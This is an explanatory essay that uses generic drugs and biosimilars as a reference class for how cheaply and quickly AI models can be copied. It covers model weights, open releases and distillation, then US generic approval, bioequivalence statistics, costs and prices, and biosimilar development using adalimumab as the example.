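# Generic drugs and biosimilars as a model of how easily AI systems can be copied

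## What the comparison between drug copies and AI copies asks

Generic drugs and biosimilars are copies of medicines that another company developed first. A generic copies a small-molecule drug such as aspirin and contains the same active ingredient. A biosimilar copies a biologic, a medicine made from living cells, and is highly similar to the original but not identical. Generics are cheap and plentiful, while biosimilars take more money and time to develop. Some writers on artificial intelligence use drug copies to help estimate how soon, and at what cost, others will have the equivalent of a capable AI system after one company builds it. Investors want to know because prices depend on the answer, and governments want to know because rules for a few developers are much less effective when many others have equally capable systems.

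### Two drugs, a file and a computation

Chemists synthesize small-molecule drugs and can determine their structure atom by atom. Every aspirin molecule has 21 atoms in the same arrangement, and two factories using different chemical routes produce the same substance. Anyone with a laboratory can identify a tablet's active ingredient without the manufacturer's help.

A biologic is usually a large protein. Engineers put a DNA sequence that codes for the protein into cells, grow the descendants of one such cell (a cell line) in tanks, and purify what the cells produce. The output is a mixture of slightly different forms of the protein. Genentech's *Building Biologics* describes therapeutic antibodies as far larger and more complex than molecules like aspirin, and reports that some biologics take up to 18 months to produce. Genentech sells biologics and gains if they look hard to copy, but critics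 of the industry agree that they are. Price and Rai, law professors who argue for more disclosure, write in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* (2021) that scientists often do not know the precise structure of a monoclonal antibody (an antibody that binds to a single target). To reproduce one verifiably, a copier typically needs to know the original cell line and the conditions in which it grew, which is the point of the industry slogan "the process is the product". Landslide's *Patents and Drug Pricing* (2025) explains that American law has separate statutes for the two kinds of drug, the Hatch-Waxman Act for small molecules and the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act (BPCIA) for biologics.

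On the AI side, the finished product is a file. A model consists of code, which specifies a sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, the numbers used in those operations. Training sets the weights, and together with the code they determine what the model does. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a model often has billions of weights, usually in an interoperable format, so other people's computers can load them. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes this file. The typical open model comes without the data or source code behind it, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Open-recipe releases, which add the data, code and settings needed to attempt the training again, are rarer.

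A training run is the computation that produces the weights. It starts from random numbers, then repeatedly has the model make predictions and adjusts the weights to make them less wrong. UT Austin's *How Models Are Made*, a set of lecture slides, separates pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, from post-training, in which developers tune it on demonstrations and preferences. Both change the weights, but ordinary use leaves them the same, even after a million questions. A frontier training run, which aims to match or surpass the best existing models, involves more than one giant pass over text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

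### Five questions about copying

Copyability is how cheaply, quickly and exactly someone other than the maker can produce a working equivalent of a product. For a drug or a model alike, it comes down to five questions:

- What does the copier hold: the object itself, a sample of it, or the recipe?
- What counts as "the same"?
- What does the first copy cost, in money and time?
- What does each further copy cost?
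- Whom must the copier convince that the copy is good?

An object, in this sense, is something the copier can duplicate directly, while a sample is something the copier can study but not duplicate. The distinction hardly matters for aspirin, because a chemist can identify the molecule from a tablet. A vial of antibody is only a sample, because the manufacturer keeps the cells that made it. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the object. A competitor who wants to match a model with secret weights has only the model's answers, which anyone can buy through an online interface, and whatever the developer has published about its methods.

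Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists seven things that together determine how a trained model behaves: the training code, the dataset, the settings (such as how far each step moves the weights), the random numbers used in the training run, the software toolchain, the hardware, and the resulting weights. A developer who publishes only the weights, only the code, or only the data has not given others enough to rebuild the model.

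The early history of Llama, a language model from Meta, shows that having the recipe for a model can be very different from having the model. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and shared its code and training details, but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites Llama at this stage as a case of code without weights. For a week, most outsiders had much of the recipe but not the model. The weights leaked on 3 March, and after that anyone could get the model without training anything.

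Two versions of aspirin are the same if their molecules match, and two files are the same if their bits match, which a computer can confirm in moments. A second training run needs a looser standard. Hatta points out that even if developers release every component, someone who repeats the training may not get identical weights. To meet the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, developers must provide enough information about their data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". That wording resembles the "highly similar" standard that regulators apply to biosimilars, and it doesn't specify which differences matter.

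How close a copy seems to the original can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares models with downloadable weights against the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. The open models trailed by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by roughly eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can read. A copy that looks nearly level on public tests may therefore be most of a year behind on tasks its developers haven't tuned it for.

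The four cases differ most in the cost of the first copy. Downloading a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, according to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). Makers of biosimilars must spend heavily on research to recreate a manufacturing platform that the original producer keeps secret, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Risk of Pervasive Trade Secret Practices Within the Life Sciences* (2022). To match a rival by training its own model, an AI developer needs chips, data and staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes three ways a developer short of computing power can get more from what it has. It can improve its own algorithms and data faster than richer competitors do, replicate their innovations, or draw on their models, for instance by training on text those models generate. The last method overlaps with distillation,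 in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs without needing access to its weights.

After the first copy, an AI model is easier to reproduce than a drug. A generic manufacturer has to run a chemical plant, and a biosimilar manufacturer has to keep its cells alive and consistent for every batch it sells. A file of weights can be duplicated exactly at almost no cost, although running the model still takes chips and electricity. This is true of any weights, including those a competitor has just produced in an expensive training run. So reproducing a frontier model can resemble developing a biosimilar only until the first copy exists. After that, the competitor can duplicate its own file, and if it publishes the file, others can duplicate it too.

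In the United States, a company that copies a drug must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its generic delivers the same ingredient to the body in nearly the same way. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) notes that laws in nearly every state require or permit pharmacists to fill a prescription with the generic, so patients seldom have to judge it for themselves. No agency certifies that one AI model is equivalent to another, so buyers rely on benchmark scores and their own trials. This speeds up entry to the market, but it means "equivalent" has no fixed meaning for AI models.

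### Drugs as a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases that resemble the one a forecaster has to judge. The forecaster takes the typical result of those cases and its spread as a starting estimate, then adjusts for what is peculiar to the new case. The direct record of AI diffusion (the spread of a capability from its first developer to others) is only a few years long, and the products in it keep changing. Drugs have decades of dated approvals, prices and market shares. At least for small molecules, they also have a cost pattern similar to AI's, in which finding the product is expensive and making another unit is cheap.

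Generic drug makers have copied drugs quickly and thoroughly. Generics' share of US prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 75% in 2009 and 90% today, according to Carver's testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. Hemphill and Sampat report that once generics of a drug arrive, they typically take the great majority of its market very quickly. The FDA approved nearly 1,000 generic applications in 2019, by the Petrie-Flom Center's count.

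A forecaster who started from biologics would expect copying to be much slower. In *Are Trade Secrets Delaying Biosimilars?*, Price and Rai (2015) noted that five years passed between the passage of the BPCIA and the approval of a biosimilar of filgrastim, a drug that treats a shortage of white blood cells in chemotherapy patients. They cited economists who expected biosimilars to lower prices only modestly even by 2020, and they gave trade secrecy in manufacturing as a key reason. These were early days for biosimilars, but the contrast with generics is large enough to matter. A forecaster who compares AI models to generics will expect many cheap copies soon, while one who compares them to biologics will expect a few expensive copies later. The choice of comparison may therefore determine most of the forecast before the forecaster considers any facts about AI.

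### Who has drawn the comparison

In *Would You Buy Generic AI?* (2026), the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compares AI copies to generic drugs. He opens with Kirkland ibuprofen, a store brand that contains the same molecule as Advil and sells for 80% less, and writes that AI has reached its own "generic drug moment". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges $0.14 for its V3 model to read a million tokens (word fragments), while OpenAI charges $1.75 for GPT-5.2. Tunguz holds that V3 matches GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks. Drug companies get two decades of patent protection before generics arrive, but he says AI copies can appear within weeks. He ends by asking how anyone can protect an asset that others can copy in a month.

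The price gap is real, but the claim of equal quality has weak support. Tunguz's footnote for it cites the technical report on DeepSeek V3, which dates from December 2024, before GPT-5.2 existed, and so cannot contain the comparison. His two time spans also measure different things. Twenty years is the term of a patent, during which the law forbids copying that chemists could often manage much sooner. The weeks are his estimate of how long competitors need when there is no such ban, and they look too short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models behind the best at around three months in 2025, and the private benchmarks suggest a longer one. Tunguz's claim that cheap rivals come close has better support. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed to a few percent.

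A larger problem is that Tunguz uses "copied" for two different acts. One is selling access to a model whose weights have been released. Tunguz lists two American companies that do this with DeepSeek V3, Together AI at $1.25 per million input tokens and DeepInfra at $0.21. They sell the same model that DeepSeek released, just as Kirkland ibuprofen is the same molecule as the brand-name drug. DeepSeek itself charges less than either company, which is unusual for the originator in a generic market. The other act is training a separate model that does similar work, as DeepSeek did when it made V3. OpenAI has not released GPT-5.2's weights, and DeepSeek trained V3 itself, at a cost Tunguz puts at $6 million, so the two models have different weights.

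Treating "AI model" as one thing hides the difference between duplicating a finished model and making an equivalent one. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes making an equivalent as a recurring cycle in which a leading laboratory trains an impressive model, and the others then identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) raise a similar objection to debates about openness, which they think depends on separate components and is never all or nothing.

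Price and Rai drew the parallel with biologics earlier and more cautiously, in a 2021 essay. They observe that machine-learning models, like biological proteins, depend heavily on the specific process and input materials that produce them. In a footnote, they take the parallel to what they call its "logical extreme", matching the DNA sequence to the learning algorithm's source code and the cell line to the training data. They don't match the conditions in which the cells grow to anything, though the settings and hardware of a training run would be natural candidates. They consider source code a weak barrier to competitors, who can often find a free alternative, and well-curated training data a strong one.

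Price and Rai made the comparison for a legal purpose. Patent law can require the inventor of a hard-to-describe biologic to disclose the process and deposit the materials, and they wanted the Patent Office to ask the same of applicants with complex machine-learning models. They were thinking mainly of medical models that learn from examples labelled by experts, and they did not estimate how long a competitor would need to match one. Reproducing a frontier training run may be slow and expensive for the same reasons as developing a biosimilar, but that claim goes beyond theirs and is so far only a hypothesis.

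## How a generic copy of a small-molecule drug is made and approved

Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an approved drug in the United States usually had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective. *Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval* (Sertkaya, Lord and Berger, 2021), a study for the US health department, reports that the company had to complete animal studies, clinical trials and a full new drug application, much as the original maker had. From 1978 the FDA let some applicants rely on published studies instead, but few other shortcuts existed.

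The Hatch-Waxman Act created a shorter approval process, the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). The applicant must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form (such as a tablet or a cream) and route into the body as the reference product, the approved original. The label must also be the same, with limited exceptions. The applicant must prove bioequivalence, meaning that the two products deliver nearly the same amount of the active ingredient to the body at nearly the same rate. The product must remain stable in storage and come from a factory that meets the FDA's manufacturing rules. The agency approved an average of 284 of these applications a year from 1985 to 2012, and 1,027 in 2017.

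### From the brand-name tablet to the test batch

A generic manufacturer starts by buying the original drug. Identifying its active ingredient is generally simple for small molecules, as Sertkaya and colleagues note, and the label includes the structural formula.

The company then needs a supply of the molecule. It doesn't have to use the originator's chemical route, and it has good reason to avoid that route if a patent covers it. Different routes can leave traces of different by-products, so the company has to test for purity as well as identity. Many generic companies buy the active ingredient from a specialist manufacturer instead of making it themselves. The manufacturer describes its process to the FDA in a confidential document called a drug master file, and the generic company refers to that file in its application. A company can therefore sell a generic without knowing exactly how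 its supplier makes the active ingredient.

Turning the ingredient into a tablet takes longer. A tablet also contains inactive ingredients, such as fillers, binders and coatings, which affect how quickly it dissolves. The originator doesn't publish its full manufacturing method, so the copier takes the tablets apart, tries its own mixtures and compares the results. The law doesn't usually require the copy to have the same inactive ingredients, except mainly in injections, eye drops and ear drops. If the originator has patented the way its tablet releases the drug, the copier can design another release mechanism. The two tablets may then release the drug differently in a beaker but still produce the same concentrations in the blood.

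Next the company makes three larger batches of around 100,000 doses each, using a process representative of its planned commercial one. It stores samples under heat, light and other stresses to find out how long the product will last. These stability tests can take 6 to 18 months, and some companies begin testing the drug in people before the results are in.

### Why the copier can rely on the originator's trials

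The originator's clinical trials established that a molecule, at the concentrations its tablets produce in the body, treats a disease with acceptable side effects. The generic contains the same molecule, so if it also produces the same concentrations over the same period, the trial results should apply to it too. The FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)* page calls a second set of trials "costly and duplicative". The generic's manufacturer doesn't need to see the originator's trial data either, because it relies on the FDA's earlier conclusion that the drug is safe and effective.

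This saves a lot of money. Carver, whom the originators' trade association recommended as a witness, cites estimates of $31 million to $214 million for a single late-stage trial. Even the lowest estimate would exceed the whole budget for copying a simple tablet.

The argument works only if the drug's concentration in the blood is a good guide to its effect, as it is for most pills. A skin cream or an inhaled drug acts directly on the skin or airways, so blood samples may be a poor measure of how well it works. For these products the FDA asks for other evidence, sometimes a comparative trial in patients. Sertkaya and colleagues cite one such trial, of an inhaled drug, that cost around $45 million. Such a trial still tests whether two products are equivalent, but its cost removes much of the cost advantage that generics usually have.

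### The bioequivalence test

The usual study is a two-period crossover trial in healthy volunteers. Each person takes one product, waits until it has left the body, and then takes the other, with half the group starting on the generic and half on the original. Researchers draw blood repeatedly and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under that curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and its highest point (Cmax) reflects how quickly the drug is absorbed. Because each volunteer takes both products, permanent differences between people, such as body size, largely cancel out. The European Medicines Agency's question-and-answer document *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) sets a minimum of 12 usable subjects for a crossover study. Trials are often larger, and in FDA data from 2003 to 2005 they averaged between 31 and 55 people,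 depending on how variable the drug was.

For a generic to pass, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average exposure to the original's must lie entirely within 80% to 125%, for both AUC and Cmax. The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that are plausible given the trial's data, and it narrows as the trial gets larger or its measurements less variable. The limits look lopsided because statisticians analyse the ratio on a logarithmic scale, where 80% and 125% are equally far from 100% (1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25).

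Suppose 24 volunteers complete a trial of a drug whose exposure varies by 30% within the same person from one occasion to the next. The interval on the logarithmic scale is

ln(observed ratio) ± t × √(2s² ÷ n)

where n is the number of volunteers, s² is the within-person variance on that scale, and t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables. A variation of 30% gives s² = ln(1 + 0.30²), or 0.086. The square root is then about 0.085. With 24 people and two periods t is 1.72, so the margin is 0.146. Converting back from logarithms turns this margin into a factor of about 1.16, by which one divides and multiplies the observed ratio.

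If the generic's average exposure is 97% of the original's, the interval runs from about 84% to 112%, and the generic passes. If it is 90%, the interval runs from about 78% to 104%, and the generic fails, even though 90% is within the limits. In this trial, the generic would pass only if the observed ratio were between about 93% and 108%.

Both ends of the confidence interval must fall within the limits. Many people apply the limits to the product's average instead, and so believe that a generic may differ from the original by 20%. A drug whose true exposure was 20% below the original's would have at most a 5% chance of passing, however many volunteers the company recruited. A smaller difference can pass if the company measures it precisely enough. With 36 volunteers instead of 24, the generic with an observed ratio of 90% would just pass.

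Approved generics tend to be much closer to the original than that. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* examined 120 bioequivalence studies for 115 brands of generic. The average deviation from the original was 4.5% for AUC and 5.1% for Cmax, although a few products had AUC ratios as low as 90.0% or as high as 116.7%. These were the companies' own registration studies, so they can't show whether the tablets sold later were as good.

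Independent retesting offers some reassurance on that point. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* compared three marketed generics of each of 14 drugs with the originals. All 42 met the standard for total exposure. Four narrowly missed it for peak concentration, which means the trial failed to prove them equivalent on that measure, but no product was shown to be inequivalent. Both studies concern averages over groups of people. A patient who switches from one generic to another may see a somewhat larger change than either product shows against the original, since one may be slightly high and the other slightly low.

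### Development cost and time

The FDA waives the human study for some ordinary tablets if the drug readily dissolves and crosses membranes and laboratory tests show the copy dissolves fast enough. Sertkaya and colleagues made the following estimates for a simple, off-patent tablet of this kind.

| Stage | Cost | Months | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching the active ingredient | $1,000,000 | 5.5 | 90% |
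| Developing the formulation | $350,000 | 21.0 | 90% |
| Laboratory tests of equivalence | $30,000 | 1.0 | 90% |
| First stability tests | $100,000 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Making the test batches | $525,000 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Preparing the application and FDA review | $421,899 | 28.4 | 81% |
| Whole project | $2,426,899 | 58.9 | 53% |

The $2.4 million total covers only a project that succeeds. A company also has to pay for projects that fail, and it could have earned a return on its money elsewhere. To account for this, the study divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a project entering that stage reaches the market, then adds a return of 8.82% a year until launch. The first $1 million grows to about $1.9 million after the allowance for failure and to $2.8 million after the return on capital. The expected cost of all six stages is $5.3 million. The study's text gives slightly different totals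 for the same example, $2.6 million in cash and $6.5 million in expected cost, so a fair estimate of the expected cost is $5 million to $7 million.

A human bioequivalence study of a simple drug adds little to a project's direct costs. It takes about three months and costs $100,000 for 50 volunteers at $2,000 each. But only 65% of these studies succeed, so needing one lowers the project's chance of reaching the market from 53% to about 35%. Some companies adjust the tablet and try again after a failure, which the calculation mostly leaves out.

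These estimates come from interviews with 20 organisations and experts, nine of them drug manufacturers, and from a consultant's extrapolations where the interviews left gaps. The three earlier published estimates ranged from $250,000 to $25 million. Errors of this size are too small to matter in a comparison with a new drug, which Carver says costs an average of $2.6 billion and takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The $2.6 billion includes failures and the cost of capital, and is several hundred times the expected cost of the simple generic.

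The saving in time is much smaller. A simple generic still takes nearly five years, and the FDA's review accounts for almost half of that. In 2019 the average successful application went through 2.47 rounds of review, because the agency usually sent it back with a list of deficiencies. The 20% approved in the first round took 10.6 months. A company can do much of this work before the original's patents expire, so patients don't necessarily wait five years after that for a copy.

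### Market share and prices

Generics fill about 90% of US prescriptions but accounted for only 20% of prescription spending in 2019, according to figures that Sertkaya and colleagues take from the generic manufacturers' trade association. One study they cite found that a brand-name drug kept, on average, only 16% of unit sales a year after its first generic arrived.

This success depends on more than chemistry. Generics average 41% of prescriptions in 33 comparable members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, according to Carver. Manufacturers can copy the same molecules for those markets, so most of the gap must come from differences in prices, insurance, prescribing habits and the rules for pharmacists.

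The price of a generic depends heavily on how many companies make it. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), Conrad and Lutter studied 181 products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. They compared the average generic price each month with the price of the original in the three months before generics arrived, using both manufacturers' average prices and pharmacy invoices. The median results were as follows.

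| Number of generic makers | Manufacturers' price, as a share of the original's | Invoice price, as a share of the original's |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61.4% | 69.6% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 32.2% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 or more | 1.0% | 2.2% |

A single generic maker takes some of the originator's profit but has little reason to cut its price much further. Prices fall steeply when several companies sell interchangeable products and pharmacies can pick the cheapest. But markets with ten makers are unusual, and 61% of the monthly observations came from markets with one or two. Across the whole sample, the median generic price was 40% of the original's on the manufacturers' measure, which is a better guide to the price of a typical new generic than the bottom row of the table. The figures cover only retail pharmacies and leave out rebates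 that originators pay to insurers and their agents, so they may overstate the saving to whoever finally pays.

ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the health department's planning and evaluation office, reports smaller price reductions in Medicare data, about 20% with around three competitors and 70% to 80% with ten or more. It followed each drug for three years and adjusted for the size of its market. Conrad and Lutter compared medians across different drugs, so some of the fall in their table may reflect differences between the drugs that attract ten makers and those that attract one. The two studies also used different measures of price. Both support the view that prices fall as makers enter, but a forecaster shouldn't treat a 99% discount as the normal result.

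### Factories, shortages and drugs that nobody copies

Knowing the molecule doesn't guarantee a good tablet every time. Sandle, in *FDA Issues New Guidance On Therapeutic Equivalence*, warns drug manufacturers that a product that passes a bioequivalence study may not stay equivalent. A new batch of raw material, larger equipment or a move to another factory can change how a tablet dissolves, even if its formula is the same. The company has to keep checking for as long as it sells the drug. Manufacturers do this work on a large scale. AAM's *The U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report 2025* (2025), from the generic manufacturers' trade association, reports that Americans received nearly 2 trillion generic tablets, capsules and similar products over ten years.

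Low prices make this harder to sustain. AAM's *2024 Generic Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2025) blamed "race to the bottom" pricing for shortages of generics. The association's members would benefit from higher prices, so the claim needs some caution, but Conrad and Lutter, writing for the FDA, also allow that very low prices may be related to some shortages. The link is plausible because a company that earns almost nothing on a drug has little reason to keep spare capacity or replace ageing equipment, and it may leave the market. If one of the remaining factories then has to stop production, a newcomer would need years to develop its version and win approval before it could fill the gap. In October 2025 the FDA announced a pilot programme of faster reviews for companies that test and make their generics in the United States, partly to strengthen domestic supply.

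Some drugs have no generic, even when the law allows one. A company will make a generic only if it expects to earn back its development costs, and a few million dollars is hard to recover from a drug with few patients. Sertkaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of brand-name drugs with expired patents have no generic competitor, and that another 25% of brand-name markets have only one. Their best-known example of a price rise is Daraprim, the standard treatment for the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis, which went from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015. In the Medicare data, 60% of drugs with new generics had fewer than 5,000 users a month. These small markets averaged about three sellers, against nearly ten in the large ones.

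In 2017 Congress tried to make such drugs more attractive by letting the FDA speed up applications where competition is inadequate and give some first entrants 180 days of protection from other generics. By July 2021 the agency had accepted 54 requests for this status. In nine of those cases the company lost its claim to the 180 days because it did not start selling the drug within 75 days of approval.

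### The five questions answered for generics

A copier can match the active ingredient using only a sample of the finished drug. The sample is a less complete guide to the tablet, so formulation takes almost four times as long as matching the ingredient. The standard for sameness is therefore stricter for the active ingredient, which must be identical, than for the whole tablet, which only has to produce drug exposures within statistical limits.

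A company's first copy of a simple drug takes about five years and costs about $2.4 million if all goes well, or $5 million to $7 million including failures and the cost of capital. Each further tablet is cheap to make. Where ten or more companies compete, they sell at around 1% of the original price, and they probably wouldn't do so for long at a loss.

The copier relies mainly on chemistry, manufacturing records and a small study of blood samples to convince the FDA. The agency then lists the product in the Orange Book, a public register that shows pharmacists which products they can substitute for one another.

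## How a biosimilar is developed and approved

Because a biologic is a mixture of slightly different molecules, the developer of a biosimilar has to match the distribution of those molecules instead of a single structure. One example is adalimumab, an antibody that AbbVie sells as Humira for rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. It binds to tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that promotes inflammation, and stops it from acting on cells.

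### Why an antibody is a mixture

An adalimumab molecule consists of 1,330 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, arranged in two identical heavy chains and two identical light chains. *Evaluation of Methods Employed in Establishing Preclinical Similarity of Adalimumab Biosimilars* collects measurements that place its mass at about 148 kilodaltons, some 800 times that of an aspirin molecule.

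The DNA that engineers put into the production cells determines the order of the amino acids, but much else about the protein depends on the cells and their surroundings. The chains fold into a three-dimensional shape, which has to be right for the antibody to bind its target. Weak attractions between parts of the protein help hold that shape, and changes in the environment can disturb them. FDA's guidance for developers, *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025), warns that current laboratory methods may not detect every relevant structural difference between two proteins.

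Enzymes in the cell also attach a branched chain of sugars to each heavy chain, a step called glycosylation. DNA doesn't specify these sugars one by one, so two antibodies from the same cell can carry different ones. In *Quality by Design–Based Assessment for Analytical Similarity of Adalimumab Biosimilar HLX03*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) measured the sugars in ten batches of Humira. On average, 71% were of one common type, 18% carried extra galactose, and 8% were high-mannose sugars, which the cell has only partly processed. Each heavy chain also has an amino acid called lysine at its tail, which enzymes usually but not always remove.

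These variations combine to produce many forms of the same antibody. If each heavy chain could carry any of ten sugar chains and either keep or lose its lysine, it would have 20 possible forms, and two such chains could combine in 210 ways. Oxidation and clumping during storage add more forms. In *Native CZE-MS analysis of antibodies and hemoglobin*, an instrument that separates proteins partly by electric charge split Hulio, an adalimumab biosimilar, into 15 peaks, which included antibodies with one or two leftover lysines.

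Some of this variety is harmless. For example, enzymes in the body quickly remove leftover lysines. The sugars can matter more because they affect how long an antibody stays in the blood and how strongly it recruits immune cells to kill other cells. In *Consistency of quality attributes for the glycosylated monoclonal antibody Humira® (adalimumab)*, AbbVie's own scientists, Tebbey, Varga and colleagues (2015), wrote that researchers could not yet link many individual structural features to clinical results. A company developing a biosimilar may therefore have to match features without knowing whether they matter.

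The original drug also varies from batch to batch. Tebbey and colleagues examined 544 batches of adalimumab, made at four sites in tanks of 3,000 to 20,000 litres, and reported a stable product. Its binding to TNF stayed within 7 percentage points of the company's standard for more than a decade. AbbVie, which sells adalimumab as Humira, gains if the drug looks hard to match, but *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* also describes Humira's quality as unchanged when production moved between factories or increased in scale. Herceptin, a breast cancer antibody, was less stable. The share of one type of sugar gradually fell, as did the antibody's cell-killing activity. A company copying Herceptin could therefore have got different targets from batches bought in different years.

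### What the copier starts with

A company that wants to copy adalimumab can buy Humira and look up its amino acid sequence in published documents. To check the sequence, it can cut the protein with enzymes and weigh the fragments. Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Shanghai Henlius used this method to confirm the full sequence of Humira and of their biosimilar, HLX03. After checking the sequence, a company can order DNA that codes for the same protein.

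A biosimilar maker can't buy the cells that make Humira. Purification removes them from the finished drug, so a vial contains no cells that a copier could grow. *Cell line access to revolutionize the biosimilars market* (Gotham, Bocquet and Misra, 2018) states that the cell line remains the originator's property and that almost all information about it is a trade secret, as are the manufacturing details. The FDA assumes in its guidance that a biosimilar maker has "no direct knowledge" of the original process and will use different cells, raw materials, equipment and controls.

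Unlike a generic applicant, a biosimilar applicant generally can't rely on a supplier's drug master file for the active ingredient. It may hire another company to make the drug, but it has to submit the manufacturing information itself.

### Setting the targets

The developer begins by measuring the original. The FDA recommends testing at least ten batches with expiry dates that span several years, because a few batches bought together could miss much of the variation. Some companies test more. In *Analytical and Functional Similarity Assessment of ABP 710*, Saleem, Cantin and colleagues (2020) used 14 to 28 batches, depending on the test, to compare Amgen's copy of infliximab, another antibody against TNF, with the original.

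The company then decides which properties are critical quality attributes, which must stay within set limits because they may affect how safe the drug is or how well it works. Henlius gave each property one score for its likely impact and another for the uncertainty about that impact, then multiplied the two, so a poorly understood property could rank as critical even if it was probably harmless. Henlius classed the amino acid sequence as critical, along with clumps of antibody, which can provoke immune reactions, but not high-mannose sugars.

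For many attributes of moderate to high importance, Henlius required at least 90% of its batches to fall within three standard deviations of Humira's average. The standard deviation measures how much Humira's batches typically vary. If an attribute averaged 10% in Humira with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the target range would be 8.5% to 11.5%. Henlius tested six batches of HLX03, and all six had to fall within the range because five out of six is only 83%.

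It set a stricter test for binding and neutralising TNF, the functions most closely tied to how the drug works. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two products' averages had to lie within 1.5 standard deviations of zero. With ten batches of Humira and six of HLX03, and assuming both products vary equally, the interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so the observed averages could differ by no more than about 0.6 standard deviations to pass.

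One weakness of this method is that an original whose batches vary more is easier to match, because the target range is wider. The FDA therefore tells developers to consider how each attribute affects patients as well as how much it varies in the original. It also advises them to generally leave out expired batches, since ageing could widen the range artificially.

### Building a cell line and a process

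Engineers next use the DNA to create a cell line, often from hamster ovary cells. According to *Biosimilars*, a review of regulation and similarity testing, guidelines allow a different cell line from the originator's, but the choice affects the sugars attached to the protein. The FDA advises developers to keep the differences small where they can.

The first antibodies from a new cell line are unlikely to meet every target. *A Regulatory Perspective on Biosimilar Medicines* describes how the company keeps adjusting the way it grows the cells and purifies the protein, and tries new cell lines, until it gets the closest match it can. The company can change the nutrients, temperature, acidity, air supply and growing time. *Strategies to control therapeutic antibody glycosylation during bioprocessing* explains that small changes in these conditions can alter the antibody's sugars significantly.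 A change that corrects one attribute may also push another out of range.

The company then has to get the same result in commercial tanks and raise the yield without leaving the target ranges. The FDA recommends including at least 6 to 10 batches of the copy in the final comparison, some of them made at commercial scale. If the company changes its process after that comparison, it must show that the product is still comparable and may have to do more studies.

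Late changes are slow even when they succeed. Stanton (2026), in *Biosimilar Erosion Driving Uptake of Process Intensification*, reports a talk by Rhonda Duffy, chief operating officer of the Indian biosimilar company Biocon Biologics. She said an improvement in how the company makes the protein can take around 18 months to reach patients, because the company must run six-month storage tests in every vial, syringe and injector it sells.

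### Comparing the copy with the original

HLX03 had the same amino acid sequence as Humira and passed the strict tests of TNF binding. But only 2.5% of its sugars were high-mannose, compared with 8.0% of Humira's. Batches of each drug differed much less than this, ranging from 2.2% to 2.9% for HLX03 and from 6.7% to 8.4% for Humira.

High-mannose sugars make an antibody better at recruiting immune cells to kill other cells. In a test using cells engineered to be unusually sensitive, HLX03 did this less well than Humira. With immune cells from human blood, the two performed alike, and in the most realistic version of the test neither caused any killing. Henlius concluded that the difference didn't matter for the diseases it wanted to treat, including rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, where adalimumab works mainly by neutralising free TNF.

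The blood-cell results support that conclusion, although Henlius chose the tests and decided in advance that this attribute was low-risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cell killing may help treat inflammatory bowel disease, and they would have ranked it higher for that disease. They still expected the two drugs to work equally well there. Whether a biosimilar is "highly similar" depends on judgements about which differences matter, and those judgements can change with the disease.

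### The approval route that opened in 2010

Congress created the American approval route for biosimilars in the BPCIA, part of the Affordable Care Act (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The law defines a biosimilar as a product that is highly similar to the reference product, apart from minor differences in clinically inactive components, and that has no clinically meaningful differences from it in safety, purity and potency.

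Under the law an applicant has to submit three kinds of evidence, though the FDA may waive any that it considers unnecessary:

- laboratory studies of structure and function
- an assessment of toxicity, traditionally from animal studies
- one or more clinical studies, covering blood levels or effects on the body as well as immune reactions

The agency reviews this evidence in steps and may require less clinical testing when the laboratory match is closer. FDA's *Biosimilar Product Regulatory Review and Approval* explains that a biosimilar maker, like a generic maker, can rely partly on the originator's trials once it has shown similarity.

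The study of blood levels resembles the bioequivalence test for a generic, but an ordinary generic application does not include a study of immune reactions. Patients sometimes produce antibodies against a protein drug. These antibodies can neutralise the drug or cause side effects, and small differences between two versions of the protein could make them more common.

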